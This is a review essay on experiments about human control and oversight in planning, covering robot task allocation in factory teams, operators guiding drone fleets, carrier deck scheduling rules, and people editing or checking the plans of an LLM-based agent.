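When participants allocated all the work, the total time was 347 seconds longer than when the robot did, and planning took up 285 of those seconds. A factory that repeats one schedule all day only has to plan once, so after that each run takes 62 seconds longer, or about 12%. If every run needs a new schedule, the full 347 seconds are added each time.

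Assembly was significantly faster with the robot's allocation than with either of the others. The paper reports no significant difference between shared allocation and full control by the participant. Practice sped up assembly about as much as the robot's allocation did, from an average of 585 seconds in the first trial to 519 in the third. The researchers balanced the order of the trials, so the practice effect does not bias the comparison. But it does suggest caution about the planning times, because each participant allocated the whole team's work only once and had no chance to improve.

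One reason for the slower assembly may be that participants gave themselves too much work, which can delay the whole team. They took on 12% more work than the robot had given them when they chose only their own tasks, and 11% more when they allocated everything. Gombolay and Shah (2014), in *Challenges in Collaborative Scheduling of Human-Robot Teams*, report averages of 399 and 401 seconds of work, respectively, compared with 352 under the robot's allocation.

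It is unclear why people did this. Gombolay and Shah suggest that participants may have distrusted their teammates' abilities, wanted to be generous, or wanted to secure an important role. The 2015 paper adds the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take and overestimate how long other people need. Participants who chose only their own tasks also tended to fetch the kits they were going to build, while those with full control more often had a teammate fetch for them. Partial control therefore seems to have encouraged people to separate their work from the team's, which may be a poor way to use a robot that can only fetch.

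### Why people preferred the robot's allocation

Gombolay and colleagues found that participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it allocated everything, and least willing if they had to allocate everything themselves. The researchers had expected participants to like shared allocation best and robot allocation least. Participants also rated the team's performance and collaboration higher when the robot allocated the work. One participant found planning for three workers "a headache", and another liked keeping the team leader's ego out of the schedule.

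A minority disagreed. One participant who preferred full control wrote, "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Another would have accepted a slightly slower job to choose the more enjoyable tasks. Some proposed letting the robot assign the tasks but allowing a person to override it if they are bored or overwhelmed, an arrangement the experiment did not include.

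The paper concludes that people may care more about how smoothly the team works than about how much authority they have. That is plausible, but the robot's allocation both made the team faster and spared the participant several minutes of tedious arithmetic. Either could explain the preference, and the experiment can't separate them. The researchers did not tell participants their times, and found no significant link between participants' idle time and their satisfaction.

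A second experiment replaced the robot with a human co-leader, who fetched at the robot's pace and pretended to work out a schedule with pen and paper while Tercio made the real one out of sight. Participants took an average of 220 seconds to allocate everything, and assembly was again slower when they had more control. But the strong preference for giving up control did not reappear. Only the answers about satisfaction with the team's performance and whether the team had worked as fast as possible varied significantly with who had allocated the work. Shared allocation got the worst ratings.

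When participants chose only their own tasks, they also treated the human differently, taking about 11% less work than Tercio would have given them, whereas participants with a robot co-leader had taken 12% more. They also felt more liked, trusted and respected by the human. Authority over the schedule raised people's opinion of the robot more than their opinion of the human. The very small p-values for that last result overstate the evidence because the test compared every participant in one experiment with every participant in the other, counting each person many times.

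A more basic limit of the experiments as a test of human oversight is that the planner had everyone's task times and every constraint, so participants had almost nothing to add except their own tastes. In the review formula, *q*, the chance that the plan is bad, was close to zero. The trials could show the drawbacks of human involvement but gave it little opportunity to help. *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0*, a review of computer models that track workers and machines, gives examples of things a real worker may know about, such as an unusual product, a malfunctioning machine, their own discomfort or an imminent interruption. In studies of aircraft carrier decks, experienced people sometimes made better plans than an optimizing program.

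The participants were also students and young professionals from around a university, and they spent 90 minutes with a robot that did not threaten their jobs. Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge that factory workers who share a schedule with a robot for years might feel differently.

### What people miss when the robot plans

A person who leaves the planning to a robot may still have to take over if it fails. Gombolay, Bair and colleagues therefore tested whether giving the robot control over task allocation reduces the person's situation awareness (*Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, 2017). They used the same kind of team and the same three arrangements, but each of the 20 participants experienced only one.

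Once the schedule was ready, participants had three minutes to study it. About 200 seconds into the work, the experimenter stopped the team without warning and asked what each member was doing, had done and would do next. The researchers counted the tasks that each participant wrongly named or left out, and added up these errors for all three team members.

| Who allocated | Errors about current tasks | Errors about past tasks |
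|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.13 | 7.88 |
| Shared | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| Participant | 1.00 | 3.38 |

Each arrangement had only about seven people, so most of these differences could be chance. Two were statistically significant. People knew less about current tasks when the robot had allocated everything than when they had shared the allocation, and less about past tasks than when they had done all the allocating. Confidence did not follow accuracy closely, as participants who shared the allocation made the fewest errors about current tasks but were less confident about those tasks than participants who had allocated everything.

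People seem to learn the schedule better by allocating the tasks than by reading it. But some of the benefit may come from spending longer on it, because everyone had the same three minutes of study and those who allocated the tasks had already spent time working on them. An experiment that gave both groups the same total time would help settle this.

The experiment also never required people to reorganize the work, which is when awareness of the team is valuable. The researchers asked who would do the remaining tasks if the robot dropped out, but the paper gives no scores for that question. We therefore know that people lost track of the team, but not how much worse they would have been at reorganizing its work.

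Gombolay and colleagues recommend leaving the main decisions to the person if that person will probably have to intervene or if a poor intervention would have serious consequences. Otherwise, they recommend letting the robot decide to gain speed. The advice is sensible but hard to apply to rare and serious failures, where the person almost never has to step in but needs to know exactly what is happening when they do.

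### Liked tasks and busy hands

A robot can consider people's preferences without letting them assign any of the work. In another experiment in the 2017 paper, the robot asked participants whether they preferred fetching or building. It then followed that preference in one trial, ignored it in another and went against it in a third. The paper lists 18 participants, 14 of whom preferred building, although one of its analyses covers 17. As expected, people most wanted to work again with a robot that followed their preference, and least with one that went against it.

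Workload complicated this result. Participants tended to rate the team higher when they had more to do, and the robot happened to give them the most work when it went against their preference (448 seconds, compared with 373 when it followed their preference and 345 when it ignored it). Gombolay and colleagues then varied preference and workload independently in a separate experiment, also with 18 people. The robot gave participants either tasks they liked or tasks they disliked, and either a normal workload or about half of it, while the makespan stayed roughly the same.

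Ratings improved on 12 questions when people got the tasks they liked, and on 10 when they were busier. A robot that assigns pleasant tasks but leaves people idle may therefore get lower ratings than one that keeps them busy with tasks they like less. People with plenty of tasks they liked also felt more strongly that the team had worked as fast as possible, even though it was no faster. This weakens the idea that participants in the 2015 experiment chose the robot's allocation because they could tell that it saved time.

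*Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly that people can prefer a slower way of working. Eighteen people built a seven-layer coloured tower from memory. They worked alone, with a robot that helped when asked, or with a robot that brought bricks and pointed out errors on its own initiative. The robot's help made the job slower, but 67% preferred the robot that took the initiative.

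### Experiments in which people wanted to choose

Most of the later evidence suggests instead that people prefer to assign the work themselves. In *An Empirical Study on Workers' Preferences in Human–Robot Task Assignment*, Schmidbauer, Zafari and colleagues (2023) criticized the reliance on campus volunteers and recruited 25 experienced shop-floor workers. The workers did a realistic assembly job from an electronics manufacturer alongside a cobot, a robot arm that can safely share a workspace with people, once with a fixed allocation and once assigning the tasks themselves on a screen. They preferred assigning the tasks and were more satisfied with the result. They tended to give the cobot manual tasks and keep cognitive ones, such as checking, for themselves. EAPRIL's *Learning task sharing in human robot interaction* (2022), an account of the same project, adds that the workers felt more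 in control and more competent when they chose.

The difference between real workers and students may not explain why the workers wanted control and the students didn't, because the experiments also gave them different tasks. Dividing one job between yourself and a single cobot is much easier than assigning 16 tasks to three workers who share stations and face deadlines. Schmidbauer and colleagues also compared the workers' choices with a fixed allocation, not with a planner like Tercio that searches for a fast schedule. An experiment with factory workers and a good planner would show which of these differences matters.

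Tausch, Peifer and colleagues (2022), in *Human–robot interaction*, tested something close to the override that some of Gombolay's participants had asked for. In their laboratory, 87 people made goods with a robot. A support system either allocated the tasks, proposed an allocation the person could revise, or left the choice to the person. People who allocated the tasks themselves reported more autonomy and control over the process, but also more mental effort. Satisfaction appeared to be lowest when people had no influence on the allocation. When the system was involved, people's satisfaction depended on how much they trusted it. Participants preferred to allocate the tasks themselves or to be able to change the system's allocation.

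An editorial, *Human factors and cognitive ergonomics in advanced industrial human-robot interaction*, summarizes an experiment by van Dijk and colleagues that compared human-led work with work at a fast or slow pace set by a robot. Perceived workload was lower when people had more autonomy. This is compatible with the finding that more control can feel like more work, if planning takes effort but keeping up with a machine takes more.

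The experiment most favourable to human choice is reported in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026). Fourteen students and staff at an Italian research institute assembled two tangram figures, 14 pieces in all, with a robot arm. In one trial, the system assigned every piece to the person or the robot. In the other, people took whichever pieces they wanted and told the robot in ordinary speech what to do, for example to finish one of the figures. A language model turned each request into priorities, which the robot used to choose among the available pieces. Twelve people preferred choosing, one preferred the assigned tasks and one had no preference. Choosing also reduced frustration, idle time and the time to finish.

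The assigned schedule in this experiment was poor, which probably explains why the result seems to contradict the 2015 one. The schedule gave the person and the robot seven pieces each, mainly according to which pieces were near the person's hand, and the robot set the pace. People who could choose placed 8.7 pieces on average, which left less for the robot to do. Taking on extra work probably helped here because the even split had left people waiting. It probably slowed Gombolay's teams because Tercio had already balanced the load well. Since extra work by people can improve one plan and worsen another, any report of a benefit from human choice needs to include how good the machine's plan was.

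Wolffgramm, Corporaal and Groen (2025), in *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies*, looked at a wider range of decisions. Forty students assembled small batches of customized keyboards by hand and then with a cobot. One group could only pause the cobot. Another could also change its speed and decide which tasks it did, and a third could edit its programs as well. Most of those who could change the speed or the tasks did so. The resulting arrangements were often more productive and motivating than manual work. But they were frequently less reliable, meaning fewer acceptable keyboards were finished on time, and brought more psychological safety risks, such as losing track of the cobot or relying on it too much.

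Interviews suggest that workers will not agree on a single arrangement. In *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, people in manufacturing and care described robots ranging from one that acts only on explicit orders to one that works with almost no oversight. Some wanted a robot that thinks for itself but leaves them the final say. *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), a study of people working with several robots, found that many participants wanted to assign the tasks themselves because they thought it would be quicker, although it was much slower in Gombolay's experiment. Several others were happy to leave repetitive tasks and smaller steps to the robots, as long as a person guided the overall process.

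## Experiments on directing vehicle fleets and aircraft carrier decks

The planner in the factory experiments had every task time and constraint it needed. A planner for a fleet of drones has much less information, because targets move out of sight, equipment fails and commanders change their priorities. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues tested whether a person can improve such a planner's results by guiding it during a mission.

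### One operator and four vehicles

Each participant supervised a simulated fleet of two search drones, an uncrewed boat and an armed drone. The fleet had to find an unknown number of moving targets, track any that were hostile or unidentified, and destroy the hostile ones.

Operators chose the goals. They could order a search of any area, labelled and prioritised each new target, and had to approve every weapon launch. The vehicles divided the tasks among themselves and set the order, so operators had no direct part in task allocation, the decision that some factory participants had taken over from the robot.

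When a better plan was available, a button lit up and an alert sounded. The operator could then compare the current schedule with the planner's proposal and drag in a task that the proposal left out. The planner tried to fit the task in and showed the resulting schedule. If time, fuel or a more important task made this impossible, the planner removed the added task. The operator could accept the proposal, accept their own version or keep the current plan. Meanwhile, the vehicles carried on with the last approved plan. The operator had to approve new plans and weapon launches (in the loop) but only supervised the rest (on the loop).

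### How the vehicles divide the work

The vehicles allocated tasks by auction, using the consensus-based bundle algorithm that Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, describe. It alternates between two phases until the allocation stops changing:

1. **Task selection.** Each vehicle puts together a bundle of tasks it would like to do. Its bid for each task is the amount by which adding that task would raise the score of its plan.
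2. **Conflict resolution.** Neighbouring vehicles exchange bids, and each task goes to the highest bidder.

Suppose a task is worth 10 points, minus one for each minute until a drone arrives. Task P, drone 1, task Q and drone 2 lie along a line at 0, 1, 3 and 6 minutes. Drone 1 is one minute from P and bids 9 for it. It is two minutes from Q, but visiting P first means it would reach Q at minute 4, so it bids 6 for Q. Drone 2 can reach Q at minute 3 and bids 7. Drone 2 wins Q even though drone 1 is nearer, and the total of 16 points is the best possible.

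The vehicles need to share only their bids to settle the allocation, and in the experiment four vehicles could divide ten tasks among themselves in less than a second. An auction like this does not always find the best allocation, but the thesis *Consensus-based auctions for decentralized task assignment* proves that it achieves at least half of the best possible score.

The planner looked much less far ahead when it searched for new targets. It divided the map into cells and gave each a probability of hiding a target. If a vehicle saw half of a cell, the planner halved that cell's probability, and it also allowed for targets moving between cells. A vehicle with time to spare took the path with the highest total probability of revealing a target, but the planner looked only four waypoints ahead because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. With eight directions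 at each waypoint, for example, there are 4,096 paths of four waypoints and almost 17 million of eight.

A large unsearched area beyond those four waypoints had no effect on the vehicle's choice. The operator could see the area on the map as a grey patch and order a search there.

### What the operators added

After about half an hour of training, participants ran three ten-minute missions, with prompts to consider a new plan about every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. For comparison, another person played a "perfectly obedient" operator for 27 missions, accepting every plan at once and never ordering a search. The results below are for participants who worked with the planner as instructed. These participants changed about 30% of its plans.

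| Task | Result compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Searching the area | Up to 30% more area with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 |
| Finding targets | Over 20% more targets at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Tracking targets | No measurable improvement |
| Neutralising hostile targets | No significant difference |

The area searched probably evened out at 120 seconds because the planner did better with fewer interruptions. Vehicles searched only when they had nothing else to do, and new tracking or attack tasks had to wait for the next approved plan, so slow approval left more time for searching. But operators found more targets at 120 seconds without covering significantly more ground, which suggests they were better at choosing where to look and when to go back.

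Tracking involved rapid calculations about several moving objects, and the planner already kept track of targets 79% to 99% of the time. Neutralising a target followed fixed rules once the operator had labelled it hostile. A person authorised the weapon launches in both conditions, so we can't tell from the comparison whether that approval prevented any mistakes.

### How far to trust the 50% figure

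The main result comes from 9 of the 31 participants, whom Cummings and colleagues identified afterwards by statistically clustering how people had used the system. These nine had considered new plans when prompted, while the other 22 had ignored the prompts or followed them only sometimes. The nine performed significantly better than the rest.

The researchers were open about this selection, and it suits their aim of finding out what collaboration can achieve, but we can't learn from it what an average operator would add. Suppose the nine found 50% more targets than the obedient operator. If the other 22 had matched the obedient operator, the average gain across all 31 would be about 15%. If they had found 20% fewer, the gain would be almost zero.

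There is some reason to expect that the others did badly. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) found in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* that operators who ignored the planner's requests and replanned rapidly on their own initiative increased their workload and reduced the fleet's performance. People with video game experience tended to cooperate more, and poor performance was associated with negative attitudes to drones. The nine successful operators played more video games than average and had no military experience, which is a problem for a system meant for soldiers.

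The other side of the comparison also has little data, because it rests on one person. This is the lesser problem, since someone who accepts every plan has few decisions to make. The more serious one is that the obedient operator differed from the nine in two ways, never changing a plan and never ordering a search. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences, but the planner's short horizon suggests that ordering searches accounted for much of the benefit. A third group who accepted every plan but could order searches would settle the question.

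### How often to ask

The planner could produce a new plan roughly every ten seconds, far more often than a person could usefully review one. A ten-minute mission still had about 20 prompts when they were limited to one every 30 seconds, compared with 5 at the slowest setting. The 2010 study found that rapid replanning could raise workload enough to worsen the fleet's overall performance.

Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, let 29 operators set the interval between prompts anywhere from 1 second to 6 minutes, or turn the prompts off. Operators used this option in 62% of missions, but the starting interval influenced what they chose. Missions that began at 30 seconds averaged 65 seconds between prompts, compared with 102 seconds for missions that began at 120.

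Operators found the fewest targets, and tracked them for the least time, when missions began with alerts every 30 seconds. They destroyed the most hostile targets when the starting interval was 45 seconds. The starting interval made no significant difference to how often they opened the planning screen or how busy they were, so the alerts may have done harm by distracting people even when they did not lead to extra reviews. The dial for changing the interval helped operators keep their workload steady but did not improve performance overall, so the designer's default setting still matters.

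A person can also guide the planner by changing its objective. Operators of the same simulated fleet could do this during the mission in Clare, Cummings and colleagues, *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. When they could combine several objectives, they had better situation awareness and more spare attention, and they rated their own performance higher, but mission performance did not differ significantly.

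The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned drone missions with adjustable objectives. The best plans, judged by mission time and target value, came from a version that allowed no adjustment. But participants preferred having the most control. They said afterwards that they had also considered things like risk, so some of the lower-scoring plans may have been better by their own standards.

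### Veterans' rules on the carrier deck

Aircraft carrier crews traditionally replan without a computer. According to MIT News, deck handlers push metal cutouts of planes around a table called the "Ouija board" and use coloured pins to mark planes that need fuel or maintenance. *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program* (Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) tested the handlers' rules of thumb against an optimizing program in a simulation.

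The researchers drew nine rules from interviews with more than two dozen experienced naval personnel. For example, planners should change the schedule as little as possible, spread the work evenly across the deck, and work fast but never at the expense of safety. An aircraft in a true emergency should land as soon as possible.

An integer linear program describes a plan as a set of whole-number choices, with a score and constraints that are simple weighted sums of those choices. Here every choice was yes or no: does this aircraft start this task at this time step? The program looked for the plan with the lowest total cost:

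Total cost = sum over all tasks of (the aircraft's priority × the time the task ends)

Suppose two aircraft can land at minutes 10 and 20, and one has priority 5 and the other priority 3. Landing the high-priority aircraft first gives a score of 5 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 110, which is better than the 130 from landing it second. The constraints required each task to start exactly once and in the right order, and damaged aircraft to start landing by a deadline. They also prevented any catapult from serving two aircraft at once and neighbouring catapults from launching together. The solver took at most half a second in the tests, and its plans were within about 2% of the best possible for its model.

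There were three scenarios:

- **Simple:** 20 aircraft are preparing to launch when a catapult fails for good.
- **Moderate:** 20 aircraft are returning to land. One has a fuel leak and another a hydraulic failure.
- **Complex:** 18 aircraft are returning, two more have to launch at short notice, and one of the returning aircraft has a fuel leak.

One operator handled each scenario 30 times using the rules and 30 times using the program. The operator still set goals and reviewed the plan when using the program, so a person took part in both conditions. The team used nine measures, though not all applied to every scenario. They covered the length of the mission, how long crew and aircraft were active, taxiing and waiting times, use of the landing area, fuel shortages, and how soon the damaged aircraft landed.

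Ryan and colleagues report 17 comparisons across the three scenarios. The rules did better in 11, the program did better in 3, and the other 3 showed no significant difference. That sounds like a clear win for the rules, but several of the measures overlap and most of the differences were small. Mission length was almost a draw:

| Scenario | Rules (minutes) | Program (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | No significant difference | No significant difference |
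| Moderate | 55.5 | 54.4 |
| Complex | 45.9 | 47.2 |

The program's model left out the small delay that each change to the plan caused in the simulation, and the complex scenario shows this most clearly. The veterans' rules moved the leaking aircraft to the front of the landing order and moved those ahead of it back one place. The program changed the position of almost every aircraft but moved the leaking one forward by only one place. The veterans' rule of changing as little as possible avoided these delays without anyone having to calculate them.

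In the simple scenario, the program's plans kept the crew active about a minute longer per person. Ryan and colleagues think this is because the program used average crew arrival times, while the veterans' rules reflected experience of how crews move around the deck. In an earlier thesis, *Assessing the performance of human-automation collaborative planning systems*, Ryan (2011) likewise attributed the poor results of a person and algorithm working together to faults in how the system recognised a temporary condition and modelled the effects of certain actions.

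The rules were also more conservative than the program. In the moderate scenario, they moved the aircraft with the fuel leak forward by 11 places, while the program moved it by one. They put the aircraft with the hydraulic failure near the end, because a crash could close the landing strip for half an hour or more while others ran low on fuel. The program's smaller safety margins saved about a minute and caused no significant loss of safety in the tests. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the veterans may be more cautious than they need to be.

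The tests are too small to support that conclusion for rare accidents. Even if the simulation could produce a particular accident, seeing none in 30 runs would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. The Navy had published no detailed data for building the simulation, so the team relied on interviews, videos and observation, and naval staff reviewed the result. No veteran did the replanning in the tests, so they show that the rules work when someone applies them correctly but don't measure how well tired officers apply them on a crowded deck.

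Programmers can put rules into the planner if people can write them down. Ryan and colleagues suggest adding the veterans' rules as constraints or alternative objectives, which might capture much of the rules' value without another human check. Other knowledge is harder to transfer. MIT News describes a handler who knows that a pilot has a history of shaky landings and moves the plane up the order to leave time for a second attempt.

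### Human plans as a starting point

People can also help a planner that has all the information but too little time to process it. In *Interplay of Human and AI Solvers on a Planning Problem*, Ameri, Miloradović and colleagues asked 16 people to plan missions for underwater robots. The robots carried different sensors, and each task needed a particular one. The missions ranged from 10 tasks for two robots to 32 tasks for four, with time limits of 4 to 10 minutes. In three missions people started from scratch, and in three they tried to shorten an existing plan.

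The automated solver was a genetic algorithm, a metaheuristic that searches for good solutions without guaranteeing the best. It starts with a set of candidate plans, makes random changes such as swapping two tasks, and keeps the better results. It can get stuck on a plan that no small change improves. The researchers ran it both alone and with the participants' plans as starting points.

On the small missions, the solver did equally well with or without human plans. It did significantly better when it started from human plans on the large planning mission and on the medium and large replanning missions. In medium replanning, the median score, which depended on travel time and was better when lower, fell from about 54,000 to 49,000, or 9%. People working alone never beat the solver significantly, so their plans were more useful as starting points for the solver than as final plans.

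Ameri and colleagues think people notice geometric patterns on the map that the solver can't represent, but the variety of the participants' plans may also explain part of the gain. When replanning alone, the solver always began with the same supplied plan and reached much the same result. The participants' plans gave it many different starting points, and on the medium planning mission even some invalid plans led to the best solutions. A fairer test would also give the solver machine-made variations of the supplied plan. The researchers expect that the solver alone would do about as well with enough extra computing time.

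Grover, Sengupta and colleagues (2020), in *RADAR*, studied the opposite arrangement, in which a person makes the plan and an automated planner helps. They designed RADAR for fire chiefs responding to emergencies, but because fire chiefs are hard to recruit, they tested similar aids on 56 students planning a degree. One aid, validation, showed why a step would not work, such as a missing prerequisite. The other suggested ways to complete a partial plan. Each student had one aid, both or neither, and made two plans.

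Only the two aids together saved a significant amount of time compared with having neither. Students who could ask for suggestions did so about four times on average while making their first plan, but then deleted and added many steps, probably because the planner did not know their preferences. They rarely used its explanations. The groups had only 13 to 15 students each, and choosing courses is a low-pressure stand-in for fighting a fire. Still, the results suggest that a planner can help by catching errors even when people dislike its suggestions.

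### Larger fleets and language models

More recent work aims to let one person direct many more vehicles. *GURU* (2026) cites reports from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that military drones normally needed at least one operator each. A DARPA programme showed that one commander could supervise several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. Another programme considered teams of up to 250 robots. In *GURU*'s design, the person sets the mission's aims and constraints, handles exceptions and gives authorisation, which is close to the role operators had in the 2010–2012 experiments.

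Language models make it easier to give such instructions. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) combines a language model with formal rules about the order of events. It reports that planning efficiency was on average 220% higher than with manual planning, and that cognitive workload fell by 11.5%. Experts intervened more often than non-experts and got better plans. Their knowledge of the subject may explain the better plans as much as the interventions do.

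*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) also found a large drop in mental workload, but its system did much worse on complex and safety-critical tasks, where it still needed human feedback. For example, an operator who gets a weather alert might tell the drones to avoid the northwest of the area. The planner lacks this information, and the operator can provide it in one sentence without redrawing any routes.

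*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) gave operators a software adviser that recommended what to do next. On average, operators believed they could manage 7.5 drones with the adviser and 6.8 without it, but such beliefs are weak evidence of what they can actually manage. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns a single written instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones, but leaves a user study of workload and error detection for future work. That study matters because a person still has to judge the plan, and a system that makes it easy to give orders does not show how well people can judge the plans it produces. *HECTOR* (2026) argues that no single measure reliably predicts whether a plan will hold up once the robots start to carry it out.

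### Why people helped here and not in the factory

The experiments used different tasks and measures, so we can't compare their effect sizes directly. But differences in their designs probably explain much of the contrast.

| | Factory | Search fleet | Carrier deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the planner lacked | Almost nothing except personal tastes | Locations of hidden targets | Cost of changes, crew movements, some accident risks |
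| How far ahead it looked | The whole job | Four waypoints when searching | All remaining tasks |
| What the person did | Allocated tasks by hand | Set goals and approved plans | Rearranged the schedule by rules of thumb |
| When they did it | Before work began | While the vehicles kept working | While unaffected aircraft kept working |

The carrier deck best fits the argument that people know things a planning program doesn't. The veterans' rules contained facts about the deck that the program's model left out, so the program's plans could be nearly optimal according to its model and still lose time. The factory planner had no comparable gap.

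The search fleet is less straightforward, because the operators did not know where the targets were either. But they could see the whole map, while the planner considered only the next four waypoints. Much of the operators' advantage probably came from looking further ahead. The factory planner scheduled the whole job, so people had no such advantage there.

The drawbacks of involving a person also depended on when decisions were made. In the factory, the team could not start until the participant had finished planning. The drones kept flying while their operator thought, so a slow decision did not stop the mission. Involving the operator instead divided their attention, especially when prompts came too often. Human guidance did not measurably improve tracking, which needed fresh calculations every second.

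Operators also had easier decisions to make than the factory participants, who had to allocate the tasks by hand. When operators ordered a search, the auction reallocated tasks around it. A better test of human oversight in the factory would give the robot a fault that only the worker knows about and let the worker tell the planner. For the fleet, a useful test would give the planner a longer horizon and measure how much of the operators' advantage remains.

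## Experiments on editing the plans of AI agents

An AI agent's plan is easy to edit when it is a list of steps in plain language, but the edits help only if people can tell a good plan from a bad one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment with 248 people and six everyday tasks, which tested whether it helps to have people edit the plan and whether it helps to have them check each action as the agent carries it out.

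### Editing plans and checking actions

He and colleagues recruited participants online and divided them into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the agent's plans, one checked its actions, one did both and one did neither. Everyone had the same tasks in random order: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The banks and airlines were simulations. Participants earned an extra 5 pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

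The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. It first wrote a plan of numbered main steps with details underneath, and editors could rewrite, add or delete steps, or split one main step into two. Splitting mattered because the agent turned each main step into a single action, so it could miss one if a step described two.

The agent then worked through the plan, proposing one action at a time. Checkers could let it proceed, send written feedback to get a new proposal, or choose the action and fill in its details themselves. They could also ask for another attempt after seeing the result. But nobody could change the plan once the agent had started on it.

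The currency, credit card and repair plans each had a flaw, and the other three were correct. People in a pilot study had also rated the three tasks with flawed plans as riskier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a flawed plan from the effect of a riskier task.

The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5:

1. The plan does not cover what the task requires.
2. It covers the requirements but breaks the format, for example by putting two actions in one step.
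3. At least one step calls for a different action from the correct one.
4. The actions are right, but some details are missing or wrong.
5. The plan covers everything and gives all the necessary details.

They also recorded whether the agent reached the correct result, ignoring harmless extras such as a second flight search.

| Task | Plan score, unedited | Plan score, edited | Success with neither | Success with checking | Success with editing | Success with both |
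|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing made the plans slightly worse on average. It improved the currency plan but damaged all three perfect plans and the repair plan. Average success did not differ significantly between the groups. On individual tasks, the only significant differences were that editing raised success on the currency task and lowered it on the alarm task, and checking raised it on the trip task.

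In the alarm task, editing damaged a plan that was already correct. The user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except on Thursday, when it should ring at 8 in the evening. Without human help, the agent's plan succeeded 95% of the time. With editing alone, success fell to 75%. Among editors who had not lowered the plan's score, the success rate was 94%, so the loss came from the plans that people had spoiled, probably about one in five. In terms of the review formula, that compares with roughly one bad plan in ten that people repaired in the currency task.

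These figures may understate the harm, because He and colleagues excluded four participants who had each produced more than three low-quality plans. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Together they deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times.

### The trip to Japan, step by step

The trip task shows why editing and checking catch different errors. The user wants to leave on 1 October, return on 7 October and see seven attractions, including the deer park in Nara on 4 October. Hotels must cost no more than 10,000 yen a night. The agent's plan has three main steps:

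1. Collect the dates and places, work out possible routes and show them.
2. Show the routes again, ask the user to choose one and confirm the choice.
3. Find and book hotels within the budget.

This plan scored 5. Suppose an editor sees that steps 1 and 2 both show the routes and deletes step 2 as a repetition. The plan is shorter and reads better, but only step 2 would have led to a route being chosen, so the agent goes straight to booking hotels for a route that nobody has chosen.

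If the editor leaves the plan unchanged, the agent should ask the user for a choice at step 2. But it tends to choose for itself, and it proposes route 1 although route 2 fits the request. The editor could not have seen this error in the plan, because the routes did not exist when the agent wrote it. A checker who compares route 1 with the request can replace it with route 2, so that the agent books the right hotels, but if the checker just clicks "Proceed", the agent books hotels for the wrong trip.

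Checking raised success on this task from 6% to 23%, but more than three-quarters of the checkers still ended up with the wrong trip, even though the agent had shown them its choice and waited for an answer.

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, but the plan put both transactions in one step, so the agent bought the euros and stopped. Checking did not help because checkers had no way to add the missing step. Editors could fix the plan by splitting the step in two, but few did.

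Even when the plan was perfect, with a score of 5, the agent failed in 235 of 717 cases. In almost half of these failures it chose the right action but got a detail wrong, and in almost all the rest it failed to produce a valid action. Even very careful planning would not reliably prevent such errors.

GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, so its failure rates are out of date. The rule of one action per step is also specific to this agent. Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research prototype, can take several actions within a step, so it would not necessarily miss the second transaction. The findings on how people judged the plans may hold up longer.

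### Trust in good and bad plans

For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted an answer as calibrated if the person trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower. Average calibration was 0.50 or 0.51 in every group, so editing did not improve it.

Someone who trusted all six original plans would also score 0.5, because three were perfect. The people who could not edit came close to doing this. On average, they distrusted both the flawed and the perfect plans about 13% of the time, so they seem to have been almost unable to tell the two apart.

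He and colleagues think the plans were too plausible. All six were neatly organised and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." Another found planning hard and mostly kept the default plans because they looked fine.

The measure has a weakness, however, because it compares people's trust with the plan's score, although the question was about the outcome. The credit card plan scored only 3, but without human help the agent got the right result 78% of the time, so people who trusted it were usually right about the outcome but counted as miscalibrated. (He and colleagues write in their appendix that the missing step prevents the agent from completing this task correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the 78% figure.) People who distrusted the trip plan were also usually right but counted as miscalibrated,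 because the plan scored 5 but led to the right result only 6% of the time.

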